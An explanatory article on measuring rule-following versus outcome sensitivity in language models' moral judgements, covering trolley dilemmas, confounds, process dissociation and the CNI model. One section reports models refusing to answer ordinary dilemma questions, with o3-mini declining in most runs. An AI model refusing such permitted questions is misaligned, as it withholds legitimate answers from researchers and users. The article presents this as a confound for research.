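# Measuring rule-following and outcome sensitivity in the moral behaviour of language models

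## Why can one dilemma answer not show whether a model follows rules or weighs outcomes?

Moral psychologists usually study how people choose between obeying a moral rule and bringing about the better result by using sacrificial dilemmas, short stories in which someone can harm one person to prevent a greater harm to several others. Researchers now give the same stories to large language models and draw conclusions about how the models handle moral rules and consequences. A model that declines to sacrifice one person for five may be following a rule against killing, but several other dispositions would produce the same answer.

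### The standard dilemmas

The best-known sacrificial dilemmas belong to the trolley problem, which grew out of a 1967 paper by the philosopher Philippa Foot. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch dilemma, pulling a lever diverts the trolley to another track, where it kills one person. In the footbridge dilemma, pushing a man off a bridge into the trolley's path stops it, which kills him and saves the five. Both actions kill one person and save five, but people typically approve of pushing the man less readily than of pulling the lever, as Gawronski and Ng (2024) note in their review of this research, *Beyond Trolleyology*.

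Psychologists call approving of the sacrifice a utilitarian answer and rejecting it a deontological one. According to *To kill or not to kill*, a review of dilemma measures, psychologists typically define utilitarianism as the view that an action's consequences determine whether it is right, and deontology as the view that the action's nature does, so that causing harm can be wrong whatever it achieves. These labels describe answers, so someone who approves of pulling the lever need not hold any utilitarian theory. According to *Is It Fair to Kill One to Save Five?*, the mechanisms behind such answers include emotional reactions to harm, evaluation of outcomes, adherence to rules, inaction, the respondent's view of the people in the story, and the wish to make a certain impression. An answer can therefore be rule-conforming, meaning that it matches a rule, without being rule-following, meaning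 that the respondent gave it because of the rule.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) put 100 moral scenarios to five recent models from five companies. All five judged it permissible to pull the lever in the trolley problem, but they disagreed on 21 scenarios, including footbridge variants. These answers cannot show that the models agree about the arithmetic and differ over how strictly to apply a rule against killing, because of the way the standard dilemma is built. The same limit applies to human answers.

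### Two confounds

A confound is a flaw in a study's design that makes two possible causes vary together, so nobody can tell which one produced the result. Gawronski and Ng identify two confounds in the standard dilemma.

The first reason is that the respondent has only two options, and the one with the better outcome always breaks the norm. If one group approves of the sacrifice more often than another, its members may care more about saving the five, less about harming the one, or both.

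Research on psychopathy shows how badly a single dilemma answer can mislead. People with strong psychopathic traits, which include a lack of empathy and remorse, manipulativeness and disregard for social rules, tend to give more utilitarian answers. In *Do High Psychopaths Care More about Moral Consequences than Low Psychopaths*, a study of Chinese participants, the high-trait group endorsed the sacrifice more often than the low-trait group, by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.36). The link may be weaker in general, since *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites a meta-analysis that found only a small relationship between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgement. Taken at face value, even a weak link would oddly imply that callous people are especially devoted to the greater good.

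Gawronski and Ng think it more likely that such people are less bothered by causing harm, and they have data that distinguish the two explanations. They pooled studies that used the CNI model, a design that varies norms and consequences separately and estimates sensitivity to each, along with any general preference for inaction. Psychopathy was associated with much weaker sensitivity to norms (r = −.454), somewhat weaker preference for inaction (r = −.163), and somewhat weaker sensitivity to consequences (r = −.147). Several individual studies did not find this last association, so we can't be confident that people high in psychopathy care less about outcomes. But the utilitarian explanation requires a positive association, and the pooled association is negative.

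A single approval score can also hide a difference between groups. Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, told some participants to think about reasons that would justify their answers and others to go with their gut reactions. In the first experiment, with 165 people, the two groups approved of the standard kind of sacrifice at nearly the same rate (d = 0.073). But when the psychologists estimated the influences on people's answers separately, they found across three experiments that thinking about reasons reliably increased sensitivity to norms.

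The second confound is that achieving the better outcome usually requires action, while obeying the norm usually doesn't. The respondent obeys the norm by not pulling the lever or not pushing the man. Many people judge harm caused by action to be worse than the same harm allowed by inaction, a tendency called omission bias. A person with a strong omission bias will therefore look like a firm believer in the rule against killing.

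Gawronski and Ng use a modified footbridge dilemma to separate following norms from preferring not to act. A man is about to fall off the bridge into the trolley's path, where his body would stop it and save the five. A bystander could save him by grabbing his arm. Here the norm of saving a life calls for action, but more people survive if the bystander does nothing. A respondent who consistently puts norms first and one who simply prefers not to act both refuse to push in the original dilemma, so that answer alone cannot distinguish them. In the modified version, the first grabs the man's arm and the second does nothing.

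The modified case resembles a real one. In 2014 Kent Brantly, an American doctor, caught Ebola while working in Liberia. Bringing him home for treatment could save his life but risked an outbreak that might kill many others. People who opposed his return favoured both inaction and protecting the larger number of people.

### How researchers obtain an answer from a model

A language model may also give different answers to the same dilemma. A researcher writes a prompt, the text to which the model responds, and usually sends it through a programming interface as a separate request so that earlier questions cannot influence later ones. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software then picks one, a step called sampling, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice.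 At higher temperatures the software picks less probable tokens more often, and at temperature 0 it always picks the most probable one.

Runs of the same prompt often differ even at temperature 0, which should make them identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that sending a model one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. This happened because servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is. Batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which affects the rounding and occasionally changes the chosen token. Some newer models also give researchers no direct control over temperature. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5.3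 is one of them.

Researchers therefore run the same prompt many times and report how often the model gives each answer. If a model answers "no" to the sacrifice in 70 of 100 runs, someone who asked only once could get one of the other 30 answers and conclude that the model supports it.

The rate itself depends on the temperature setting and the wording. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) gave nine leading models simulated workplace dilemmas, such as whether to intervene in a chemical leak against instructions to wait. They ran each version of the main dilemmas 100 times. Paraphrases that kept every morally relevant fact moved the rate by up to 99 percentage points, and in a separate check temperature alone moved it by up to 48. Madur found much more stability. Every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of ten pairs of reworded scenarios.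 But ten pairs is a small sample, and Madur asked models what was right, whereas Libert and colleagues had them choose whether to act. It is safest to treat a model's sensitivity to wording as unknown until someone has measured it on the dilemmas in use.

Repeating a dilemma gives a more precise estimate of how often a model chooses each answer, but it doesn't remove the confounds. A thousand runs of the footbridge dilemma can establish that a model answers "no" 97 percent of the time, but they don't explain why any better than the first run did.

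### What can lie behind "no, do not push"

Some possible explanations for a model's refusal to sacrifice one person to save five also apply to people. The model may apply a rule against killing. It may give the five lives so little weight that a mild reluctance to harm decides the answer. Or it may favour inaction regardless of the norm or the number of lives at stake. Other explanations are more of a concern when testing models than when testing people.

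A learned refusal can look like rule-following. Developers train models to decline requests that look harmful, and a question about pushing a man off a bridge can trigger that training. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, tested four OpenAI models on the two trolley cases with several wordings. When the prompt named the footbridge dilemma without describing it, o3-mini refused to answer in 86 percent of runs and approved of pushing in 2 percent. That low approval rate could be mistaken for a strict rule against killing, but when Himmelreich described the scenario in full, the model stopped refusing and approved of pushing in 71 percent of runs.

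GPT-4o did something similar on the switch dilemma. When asked "Should I pull the lever?", it answered yes in only 14 percent of runs, and in 69 percent it refused or gave no clear answer. When the prompt included a description of the scenario, or when the question was whether pulling the lever is morally permissible, it answered yes in 99 to 100 percent. Himmelreich concludes that the low figure came from phrasing the question as a request for advice, and that researchers should distinguish refusals from moral judgements. In reply to the objection that a refusal is itself a moral response, produced by training in certain norms, he notes that GPT-4o often discussed the dilemma at length after first refusing, and that its share of yes answers fell from 30 to 14 percent in nine days on the same prompt and model version.

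Refusal does not explain everything in his data. GPT-4o answered the footbridge dilemma with a plain "no" in at least 97 percent of runs under each of the four wordings. Even an answer this stable does not show whether the model follows a rule, because a low weight on the five lives or a preference for inaction would also predict it.

The answer may also reflect a habit of giving a certain word. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that a yes/no question doesn't separate the verdict from the word that expresses it or from that word's place in the list of options. Some models lean towards the word "no" itself. Models can also lean towards "yes". Himmelreich found that GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" to the switch dilemma even when he reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no".

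A model may also reproduce an answer from its training text. Trolley cases are common in textbooks and blogs, and Madur considers it almost certain that the training data of all five of his models included them. Agreement on the switch dilemma may therefore reflect what people usually write about it. This is less of a concern for cases where the literature is divided.

The table sets out what each disposition, in a pure form, would produce in the two footbridge stories.

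| Disposition | "Should I push the man?" | "Should I grab his arm?" |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: do not kill, and save a life in danger | No | Yes |
| Little weight on the five, mild concern for the one | No | Yes |
| Preference for the larger number of survivors | Yes | No |
| Preference for inaction | No | No |
| Habit of answering "no" | No | No |
| Learned refusal | Declines, or "no" | Declines, or "no" |
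| Answer recalled from training text | Whatever the texts favour | Hard to predict |

The second story separates the rule from the preference for inaction, but separating other pairs of explanations requires further comparisons between cases. A researcher can distinguish a preference for inaction from a habit of answering "no" by asking "Should I let him fall?", where "yes" means doing nothing. They can distinguish an exceptionless rule from a low weight on the five lives by changing the five to five thousand, since only a model with the low weight should change its answer.

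### The idea of process dissociation

Process dissociation estimates two or more influences on a response by comparing cases in which they favour the same answer with cases in which they favour different answers. Psychologists developed it in memory research, and Conway and Gawronski first applied it to moral dilemmas, as *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* recounts.

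In one scenario that Gawronski and Ng reprint, a hospital director can stop a contagious virus with a medication whose side effects will kill one patient, a foreign student whom the virus would not kill. In one version, the virus is deadly to children and the elderly, so the case is incongruent: the norm forbids giving her the medication, but the consequences favour it. In the other version, the virus causes only severe stomach cramps, and the case is congruent because both the norm and the consequences are against giving it. A respondent who says "no" to both versions has shown no sensitivity to the change in consequences, while one who switches from "yes" to "no" has. The simplest form of the method turns answers to such pairs into two scores, one for maximising outcomes and one for rejecting harm. Because "no" means inaction in both versions, the CNI model adds cases in which the norm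 requires the director to act.

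## How does the two-condition procedure turn answers into two scores?

The two-condition procedure addresses a problem in memory research that resembles the one with dilemma answers. Someone who correctly says that a word appeared earlier in an experiment may recollect seeing it or may only find it familiar, and the answer is the same in both cases. In 1991 the psychologist Larry Jacoby found a way to estimate how much each contributes. People saw one set of words, heard another, and then took a recognition test under one of two instructions. Under the inclusion instruction they answered "old" to words from either set, so both recollection and familiarity led to "old" for seen words. Under the exclusion instruction they answered "old" only to words they had heard, so people who recollected seeing a word answered "new", while those who only found it familiar still tended to answer "old". The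 drop in "old" answers to seen words from the inclusion to the exclusion instruction therefore measures recollection.

*Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making* (Conway and Gawronski, 2013) used a congruent and an incongruent version of each story instead of the two instructions.

### The dilemma pairs

Their set contains ten such pairs. *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others* (Christov-Moore, Conway and Iacoboni, 2017) describes the one about a crying baby. Townspeople are hiding from soldiers, and a baby is about to cry and give them away. Smothering the baby would kill it but keep the group hidden. In the incongruent version, the soldiers will murder everyone they find, so killing the baby saves lives. In the congruent version, the soldiers will only force the townspeople to do hard labour, which is too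 small a harm to justify a death. The norm against killing the baby is the same in both. The respondent judges whether the action is appropriate or not appropriate.

Most of the pairs work like this one, with a smaller benefit in the congruent version. Torturing someone stops either a deadly bomb or a messy paint bomb, and severely harming laboratory animals leads to either a cure for AIDS or a better facial cleanser. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* reprints a pair that instead increases the harm in the congruent version. A driver can avoid hitting a mother and child only by swerving into an old lady in the incongruent version, or into a group of children in the congruent version.

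### Deriving the scores

Conway and Gawronski treat each answer as the result of two steps. With probability U, concern for outcomes determines the answer, and the respondent accepts harm when it brings the better result and rejects it when it doesn't. If concern for outcomes doesn't determine the answer, unwillingness to cause harm does so with probability D, and the respondent rejects the harm in both versions. If neither determines the answer, the respondent accepts the harm in both.

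| What settles the answer | Probability | Congruent case | Incongruent case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | U | Reject harm | Accept harm |
| Unwillingness to cause harm | (1 − U) × D | Reject harm | Reject harm |
| Neither | (1 − U) × (1 − D) | Accept harm | Accept harm |

Adding up the ways of rejecting harm in each column gives two equations:

P(reject harm, congruent) = U + (1 − U) × D

P(reject harm, incongruent) = (1 − U) × D

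The second expression also appears in the first, so subtracting one equation from the other leaves U alone:

U = P(reject harm, congruent) − P(reject harm, incongruent)

Dividing the second equation by 1 − U then gives D:

D = P(reject harm, incongruent) / (1 − U)

U is how much more often a respondent rejects harm when it does no good than when it is beneficial. The denominator of D, 1 − U, equals the rate of rejecting harm in incongruent cases, where the harm is beneficial, plus the rate of accepting it in congruent cases, where it is not. D therefore compares these two rates.

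Suppose two language models both reject harm in 60 percent of incongruent cases. They would score the same on the standard dilemmas, which are all incongruent. The first model rejects harm in 95 percent of congruent cases, so its U is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 and its D is 0.60 / 0.65 = 0.92. The second rejects harm in only 65 percent of congruent cases, so its U is 0.05 and its D is 0.60 / 0.95 = 0.63. The first model rarely accepts harm unless something is gained by it, whereas the second accepts harm in 35 percent of cases when nothing is gained and 40 percent when something is.

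The gap between the two D scores depends on the order of the steps. In Conway and Gawronski's equations, sensitivity to outcomes determines the answer whenever the two tendencies conflict. If unwillingness to harm came first, D would be the rate of rejecting harm in incongruent cases, which is 0.60 for both models, and U would be 0.88 for the first and 0.13 for the second. The first model is much more sensitive to outcomes under either order, but it is more averse to harm only under the order that Conway and Gawronski chose.

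The formulas also have two problems. U is negative if a respondent rejects harm more often when it helps than when it doesn't, a pattern the table doesn't include. If U is exactly 1, D is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero.

*Social class and moral judgment* suggests calling U an outcome-maximising tendency and D a harm-rejecting tendency, names that don't imply a moral theory.

### Evidence that the scores move separately

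If U and D measure different things, it should be possible to change one without changing the other. Conway and Gawronski tested this in two experiments. In one, some participants judged the dilemmas under cognitive load, doing a second demanding mental task at the same time. This lowered U and left D unchanged. In the other, the researchers tried to increase empathy by showing people photographs of the victims, which raised D and left U unchanged. They also compared the scores with personality measures. People with higher D scores reported more concern for others, more perspective-taking and more religiosity, while people with higher U scores reported more enjoyment of effortful thinking. Both scores were higher in people who attached more importance to being moral. Conway points out in *The Process Dissociation of Moral Judgments* that ordinary dilemma answers had hidden this last link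 because the two tendencies pull those answers in opposite directions.

A later experiment in *Is It Fair to Kill One to Save Five?* shows how large a selective effect can be. The experimenters described the potential victim as either innocent or guilty. Average D was 0.41 standard deviations above the mean for innocent victims and 0.43 below it for guilty ones. Average U was −0.09 for innocent victims and 0.11 for guilty ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

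The load result is less secure. It matters because it tests the influential dual-process theory, which holds that quick emotional reactions lead people to reject harm and slower reasoning leads them to accept it for the greater good. If the theory is right, anything that hampers reasoning should make people less utilitarian. Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020), in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, list twelve publications in which hampering or encouraging reasoning had the predicted effect and ten in which it did not.

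Patil and colleagues asked whether people who reason more, or better, give more utilitarian answers. Two of their eight studies used ordinary dilemmas, with 1,127 and 109 participants, and compared the answers with results from thinking-style questionnaires and reasoning tests. The combined association was not reliably different from zero, and a Bayesian analysis favoured no association by only 2.45 to 1, which is too weak to be conclusive. In a third study, they scanned 50 people's brains and found that those who gave more utilitarian answers had a thicker cortex in a region that neuroscientists associate with reasoning.

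The other five studies used Conway and Gawronski's pairs, with 2,125 participants in total. The largest, with 1,029, repeated the questionnaires and reasoning tests. The other four used a learning game in which players choose between spaceships that carry them to planets where aliens hand out treasure. In a version with a moral theme, they choose between doors leading to rooms where a button gives someone an imaginary electric shock. Some players mostly repeat whatever worked last time, while others work out which choice leads where. The game measures how much each player relies on the second strategy, which takes more effort.

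Across these five studies, people who scored higher on reasoning had higher U scores on average, but reasoning had no overall link with D. Separating the scores helped, because ordinary dilemma answers had given no clear result on the same question. The evidence is still modest, since only some of the individual measures were significantly associated with U, and the associations with D varied considerably between measures. The studies are also correlational, so they can't establish that reasoning causes higher U scores.

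Other manipulations change both scores. In three experiments, *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* compared harm as a means with harm as a side effect, and two of the experiments also compared harm that someone inflicts directly with harm that a mechanism delivers. Using harm as a means raised D and lowered U, and so did inflicting it directly. These results don't refute the procedure, since one feature of a story can affect two tendencies, but they do show that a change in U or D need not come from a single mental process.

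D is particularly hard to interpret. Christov-Moore and colleagues scanned people's brains while they watched videos of needles piercing a hand, and gave them the dilemmas at least a month later. Activity in one region of the frontal cortex predicted D but not U, which suggests that D reflects a reaction to other people's pain. The study had only 19 participants, so this evidence is weak. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* also cites evidence that explicit thinking about moral principles can raise D. A high D score could therefore come from a rule, a feeling about harm, or both. In *The Dual Process Model Is Dead; Long Live the Dual Process Model*, Conway (2020) drew on five studies with 1,527 participants and concluded that process dissociation contradicts the original "hard" dual-process theory, though a softer version may be partly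 right.

### How well do the scores describe an individual?

Conway and Gawronski offered U and D as scores for both individuals and groups. In *Challenges in Process Dissociation Measures for Moral Cognition* (2020), Kunnari, Sundvall and Laakasuo argue that the two scores are poor measures of individuals.

Kunnari and colleagues' first objection is that the formulas alone can produce some of the evidence for two processes. In Conway and Gawronski's data, the traditional score, which is the share of incongruent dilemmas in which a person rejects harm, correlated negatively with U and positively with D. Conway and Gawronski took this as a sign that the traditional score mixes two processes. Kunnari and colleagues simulated 10,000 respondents who answered ten congruent and ten incongruent dilemmas at random, and the traditional score still had a correlation of −0.71 with U and 0.68 with D.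 U is the congruent rejection rate minus the incongruent one, and the traditional score is the incongruent rate itself, so U tends to fall when the traditional score rises. If the two rates vary equally and independently, the correlation between U and the traditional score is −1/√2, or about −0.71.

In a second simulation, each simulated person answered fairly consistently within each type of dilemma and rejected pointless harm more often than beneficial harm (68 percent versus 35 percent overall). The correlations were −0.66 and 0.57. Random and orderly answers thus produce nearly the same pattern, so the pattern can't count as evidence for two processes.

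Supporters of the procedure also point out that U and D hardly correlate. Friesdorf, Conway and Gawronski (2015) reanalysed 40 studies in *Gender differences in responses to moral dilemmas* and found an average correlation of only 0.10. Kunnari and colleagues accept that the formulas do not force this result, but they note that U and D would have a strong negative correlation if everyone rejected harm equally often in congruent cases. The near-zero correlation therefore depends on some people accepting pointless harm more often than others, and those people may simply have understood the stories differently from the researchers.

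The equations allow any combination of U and D between 0 and 1, but U restricts the values D can take when each person gives only a few answers. With ten dilemmas of each type, someone with a U of 0 can have a D of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, but someone with a U of 0.9 can have only a D of 0 or 1. Kunnari and colleagues also object that the scores therefore cannot vary independently. This goes too far, because the gaps between possible values would shrink with more answers. However, a higher U does leave less information about D, because D is estimated from the cases that outcomes did not settle.

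The most damaging results come from real answers. Kunnari and colleagues gave nine of the ten pairs to 1,010 people online. On average, participants accepted harm in 56.8 percent of incongruent cases and 23.9 percent of congruent ones. With these group rates, the formulas give a U of 0.33 and a D of 0.64. The formulas weight all the dilemmas equally, but the pattern of answers varied widely between them. In the car accident, 66.8 percent of people accepted the harm only when it gave the better outcome, as the design intends. In a dilemma about abortion, 73.6 percent accepted the action in both versions. In one about a soldier who suspects that a person approaching a checkpoint is a bomber, 56.9 percent rejected shooting in both.

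People's answers to one dilemma also barely predicted their answers to another, with a median correlation between dilemmas of 0.06, ignoring sign. To estimate reliability, Kunnari and colleagues repeatedly split the nine pairs at random into two groups, calculated each person's scores from both, and checked how well the two sets agreed. After a standard correction for each group having fewer pairs than the full battery, the average reliability was 0.30 for U and 0.33 for D, so most of the variation in people's scores was noise. Psychologists usually want a reliability of at least 0.7.

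Kunnari and colleagues acknowledge that their critique does not apply to group comparisons, because errors in individual scores can cancel out when researchers average over many people. They also gave participants a separate set of 12 dilemmas, and people who accepted more harm in these had higher U scores (r = 0.22) and lower D scores (r = −0.43). The scoring formulas can't have produced these correlations, because the U and D scores were calculated from answers to different dilemmas.

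They suggest another explanation for results like those of Patil and colleagues. People who reason carefully may also read carefully, and so make fewer mistakes on congruent dilemmas, which would raise their U without any greater concern for outcomes. But if someone accepts fewer pointless harms and answers the incongruent dilemmas as before, D would normally rise too, and Patil and colleagues found no overall link between reasoning and D. Careless reading may therefore explain part of the association between reasoning and U, but it doesn't explain the whole pattern.

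Conway was one of the two reviewers of the article by Kunnari and colleagues, but neither he nor Gawronski appears to have published a direct reply. Researchers have kept using the dilemmas both to compare groups and to study differences between individuals. In *Effects of Money on Utilitarian and Deontological Inclinations in Moral Judgments*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) had 102 people unscramble sentences about either money or neutral topics. The money sentences raised U without significantly changing D. Noisy individual scores matter less in a group comparison like this. In their second study, with 488 people, those who cared more about money had higher U and lower D scores. The critique applies more to this result because it relies on differences between individuals.

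Asking a language model each dilemma hundreds of times doesn't remove the differences between its answers to different dilemmas, so its U and D could still change a great deal if the researcher chose ten other stories. Human averages also vary. *No Detectable Effects of Chronic Stress on Moral Decision-Making Are Found* reports an average U of 0.19 and D of 0.47 on a different set of dilemmas, both well below the figures from Kunnari and colleagues' sample. A model's scores are therefore comparable only with those of people who answered the same dilemmas.

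### Rejecting harm by doing nothing

Better dilemmas and more answers would not remove the confound between norms and inaction, which affects D in particular. In all of Conway and Gawronski's dilemmas, the respondent rejects harm by not acting, so a model that always declines to act has a U of 0 and a D of 1, the same scores as a model that never breaks the rule against harm. The D of 0.92 in the earlier example could mean either that the model usually follows a norm when outcomes don't settle its answer or that it usually prefers to do nothing.

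Memory researchers met a similar problem. Someone who answers "old" very readily gets a higher familiarity estimate without finding more words familiar. U is less affected by a preference for inaction. If the preference comes into play only when outcomes haven't settled the answer, it adds equally to both rejection rates and cancels out in the subtraction. If it is strong enough to override outcomes, it lowers U too. Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues introduced the CNI model in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* to separate inaction from norms.

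## How does the four-condition design separate norms from a preference for inaction?

The CNI model of Gawronski and colleagues distinguishes respondents who follow norms from those who dislike acting by adding dilemmas in which someone will come to harm unless the respondent acts. In half of the dilemmas, a proscriptive norm forbids the action, and in the other half, a prescriptive norm requires it. Within each half, acting does more good than harm in some dilemmas and more harm than good in others, which makes four types.

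### The virus dilemma in four versions

The virus dilemma has a version for each of the four types. Two versions involve the fatal medication. In the other two, the foreign student has an immune deficiency and will die of the virus unless the hospital director takes her out of quarantine and sends her home for treatment, which may spread the virus.

| | Benefits exceed costs | Costs exceed benefits |
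|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids acting | The medication kills the student and stops a virus that is deadly to children and the elderly | The medication kills the student and stops a virus that causes stomach cramps |
| Norm requires acting | Sending her home saves her life and may spread a virus that causes stomach cramps | Sending her home saves her life and may spread a virus that is deadly to children and the elderly |

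A deadly virus is a reason to give the medication but a reason not to move the student. A respondent who simply acted more often whenever the word "deadly" appeared would look sensitive to consequences in the top row, but would respond in the wrong direction in the bottom row. We can detect this by comparing the two rows, but not from the top row alone.

Gawronski and Ng explain that the type of norm depends on whether the action directly causes or prevents one person's death. The consequences are the action's effects on everyone, including that person. "Sensitivity to norms" therefore has a narrow meaning in this model. "Always maximise benefits" is a moral norm in the ordinary sense, but a respondent who obeyed it would score high on C and zero on N.

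### From answers to three scores

The model is a multinomial processing tree, which breaks each answer into up to three steps. With probability C, consequences determine the answer, and the respondent acts if the benefits exceed the costs and otherwise does nothing. If consequences don't determine it, the norm does with probability N, and the respondent avoids the forbidden action or performs the required one. If neither determines it, the respondent does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I, regardless of the consequences or the norm.

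| What settles the answer | Probability | Forbidden, beneficial | Forbidden, costly | Required, beneficial | Required, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | C | Act | Don't act | Act | Don't act |
| Norm | (1 − C) × N | Don't act | Don't act | Act | Act |
| Preference for inaction | (1 − C) × (1 − N) × I | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act |
| Preference for action | (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I) | Act | Act | Act | Act |

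Let R stand for the probability in the last row, so that R = (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I). Adding up the ways of acting in each column gives the four equations that Liu and Liao (2021), in *CAN Algorithm*, write out before proposing a different way of scoring the answers:

P(act, forbidden and beneficial) = C + R

P(act, forbidden and costly) = R

P(act, required and beneficial) = C + (1 − C) × N + R

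P(act, required and costly) = (1 − C) × N + R

Suppose a language model has C = 0.2, N = 0.5 and I = 0.6. Then R = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16. The equations predict that the model will act in 36 percent of cases where action is forbidden and beneficial, 16 percent where it is forbidden and harmful, 76 percent where it is required and beneficial, and 56 percent where it is required and harmful.

A researcher can calculate the parameters from these four percentages alone. When the balance of costs and benefits changes but the norm stays the same, the rate of acting changes by C, which is 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20. When the norm changes but the balance stays the same, the rate changes by (1 − C) × N, which is 0.56 − 0.16 = 0.40, so N = 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5. The rate of acting in forbidden and costly cases is R, so 0.16 = 0.8 × 0.5 × (1 − I), and I = 0.6. If C were 1, no answers would be left for estimating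 N or I, just as D is undefined when U is 1.

The two-condition procedure uses only the first two percentages. It gives this model a U of 0.84 − 0.64 = 0.20, the same as C, and a D of 0.64 / 0.80 = 0.80. In terms of the CNI model, D equals N + (1 − N) × I, so respondents with very different values of N and I can have the same D. The table shows three respondents with a D of 0.80 and a C of 0.2.

| Respondent | N | I | Forbidden, beneficial | Forbidden, costly | Required, beneficial | Required, costly |
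|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conforms to norms, otherwise acts | 0.8 | 0 | 36% | 16% | 100% | 80% |
| Mixed, as in the example | 0.5 | 0.6 | 36% | 16% | 76% | 56% |
| Ignores norms, prefers inaction | 0 | 0.8 | 36% | 16% | 36% | 16% |

Their answers are identical when the norm forbids the action. When the norm requires the action, their rates of acting in beneficial cases range from 36 to 100 percent.

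A high I does not prove that a respondent has no moral rule. Someone might believe that killing is always wrong but that saving a life is optional, and so do nothing in all four versions. That person would have an N of 0 and an I of 1, the same scores as someone who simply dislikes acting. Gawronski and Ng accept that the pattern behind I fits the rule "first, do no harm" and could be called deontological. They score it separately because the same influence can affect N and I differently. N therefore measures conformity to prohibitions and requirements together, and a high N shows only that answers conform to those rules.

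### Fitting the equations to real answers

Real percentages rarely satisfy the four equations exactly, so researchers estimate the parameters by maximum likelihood. A program tries different values of C, N and I and keeps the set that makes the observed answers most probable.

Lu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *More utilitarian judgment in Internet addiction?*, gave six stories, each in four versions, to 89 Chinese participants with high scores on an internet addiction test and 38 with low scores. Across both groups, participants acted in about 49 percent of cases when acting was forbidden but beneficial, and 35 percent when it was forbidden and costly. When acting was required, the figures were 69 percent if it was beneficial and 59 percent if it was costly. The change in consequences thus shifted answers by about 14 percentage points when the norm forbade acting and 10 when it required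 acting. The best-fitting C lies between the two, at 0.12, with N at 0.25 and I at 0.45. These values reproduce all four percentages to within about one point.

The G² statistic measures the remaining mismatch between the model and the data. With one testable constraint, a G² above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5 percent level. Lu and colleagues obtained 0.95, so the model fitted well.

A good fit proves little, however. The model uses three parameters to describe four percentages, which leaves only one relationship for the data to contradict. Liu and Liao show what it is by calculating C twice, once from each kind of norm. The two results must agree:

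P(act, forbidden and beneficial) − P(act, forbidden and costly) = P(act, required and beneficial) − P(act, required and costly)

Consequences must shift answers by the same amount under both kinds of norm. The respondent who reacts only to the word "deadly" fails this test because the shifts have opposite signs, but a respondent who flips a coin or never acts passes. The test also can't detect whether prohibitions have a stronger effect than requirements, since such a difference leaves both shifts unchanged. *Invariance violations and the CNI model of moral judgments* reports evidence from a modified task that the two do differ in strength.

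Averages can pass the test even when they describe no single answer well. Imagine a language model that always chooses the better outcome in three stories and always follows the norm in three others. It acts in 50 percent of cases where action is forbidden and beneficial, none where it is forbidden and harmful, all where it is required and beneficial, and 50 percent where it is required and harmful. Changing the consequences shifts the rate of action by 50 points under both norms, so the fit is perfect, with a C of 0.5 and an N of 1. Yet the model never mixes the two influences within a story, and it ignores norms in half of the stories. N is still 1 because it describes only the answers that consequences did not settle.

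The test's result also depends on the amount of data. In the study by Lu and colleagues, each of the four percentages is based on 762 answers. If these were independent, the two shifts would have to differ by about seven percentage points for the test to reject the model. With many thousands of answers from a language model, a much smaller difference could be significant, so the size of the difference is more informative than whether it is significant.

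In an online discussion of the original paper by Gawronski and colleagues, the philosopher Nick Byrd asked why the I parameter should measure a preference for inaction rather than whatever remains after removing the effects of consequences and norms. Gawronski replied that the parameter refers to inaction by definition, because it stands for doing nothing in all four types of dilemma. He added that a good fit between the model and the data does not rule out other influences on people's answers.

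### What the extra dilemmas reveal

The fit test is weak, but the additional dilemmas can still settle questions that the older methods leave open. Lu and colleagues found that the high-addiction group accepted the standard kind of sacrifice in 54 percent of cases and the low-addiction group in 38 percent. The high-addiction group also had a lower D, which could mean less regard for norms or less reluctance to act. With all four types of dilemma, N was 0.20 in the high-addiction group and 0.36 in the low-addiction group, while C and I did not differ reliably. The lower D therefore seems to come from less regard for norms.

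The four-condition design also changed the interpretation of Conway and Gawronski's finding that cognitive load lowers U. Gawronski and colleagues tested load in two studies with all four types of dilemma. Load raised I from 0.47 to 0.52 in one study and from 0.46 to 0.55 in the other, but did not reliably change C or N. Load may therefore have made people more reluctant to act rather than less concerned about outcomes.

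### The dilemma battery

The original battery has six stories with four versions each, making 24 dilemmas. The stories draw on real events that people argued about. Besides the Ebola case behind the virus dilemma, Gawronski and Ng list the assisted suicide of Brittany Maynard, an American with brain cancer; the killing of the American journalist James Foley by ISIS; the use of torture to find an abducted child in Canada; and disputes over withdrawing life support to obtain organs and over using unapproved vaccines against Ebola.

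With 24 dilemmas, each person gives only six answers of each type, too few to estimate that person's parameters well. In the same online discussion, Gawronski called this the model's one major limitation and said it restricted the method to comparing groups. A later battery doubled the number to 48. *To kill or not to kill* notes that this was meant to make the model more suitable for studying individuals.

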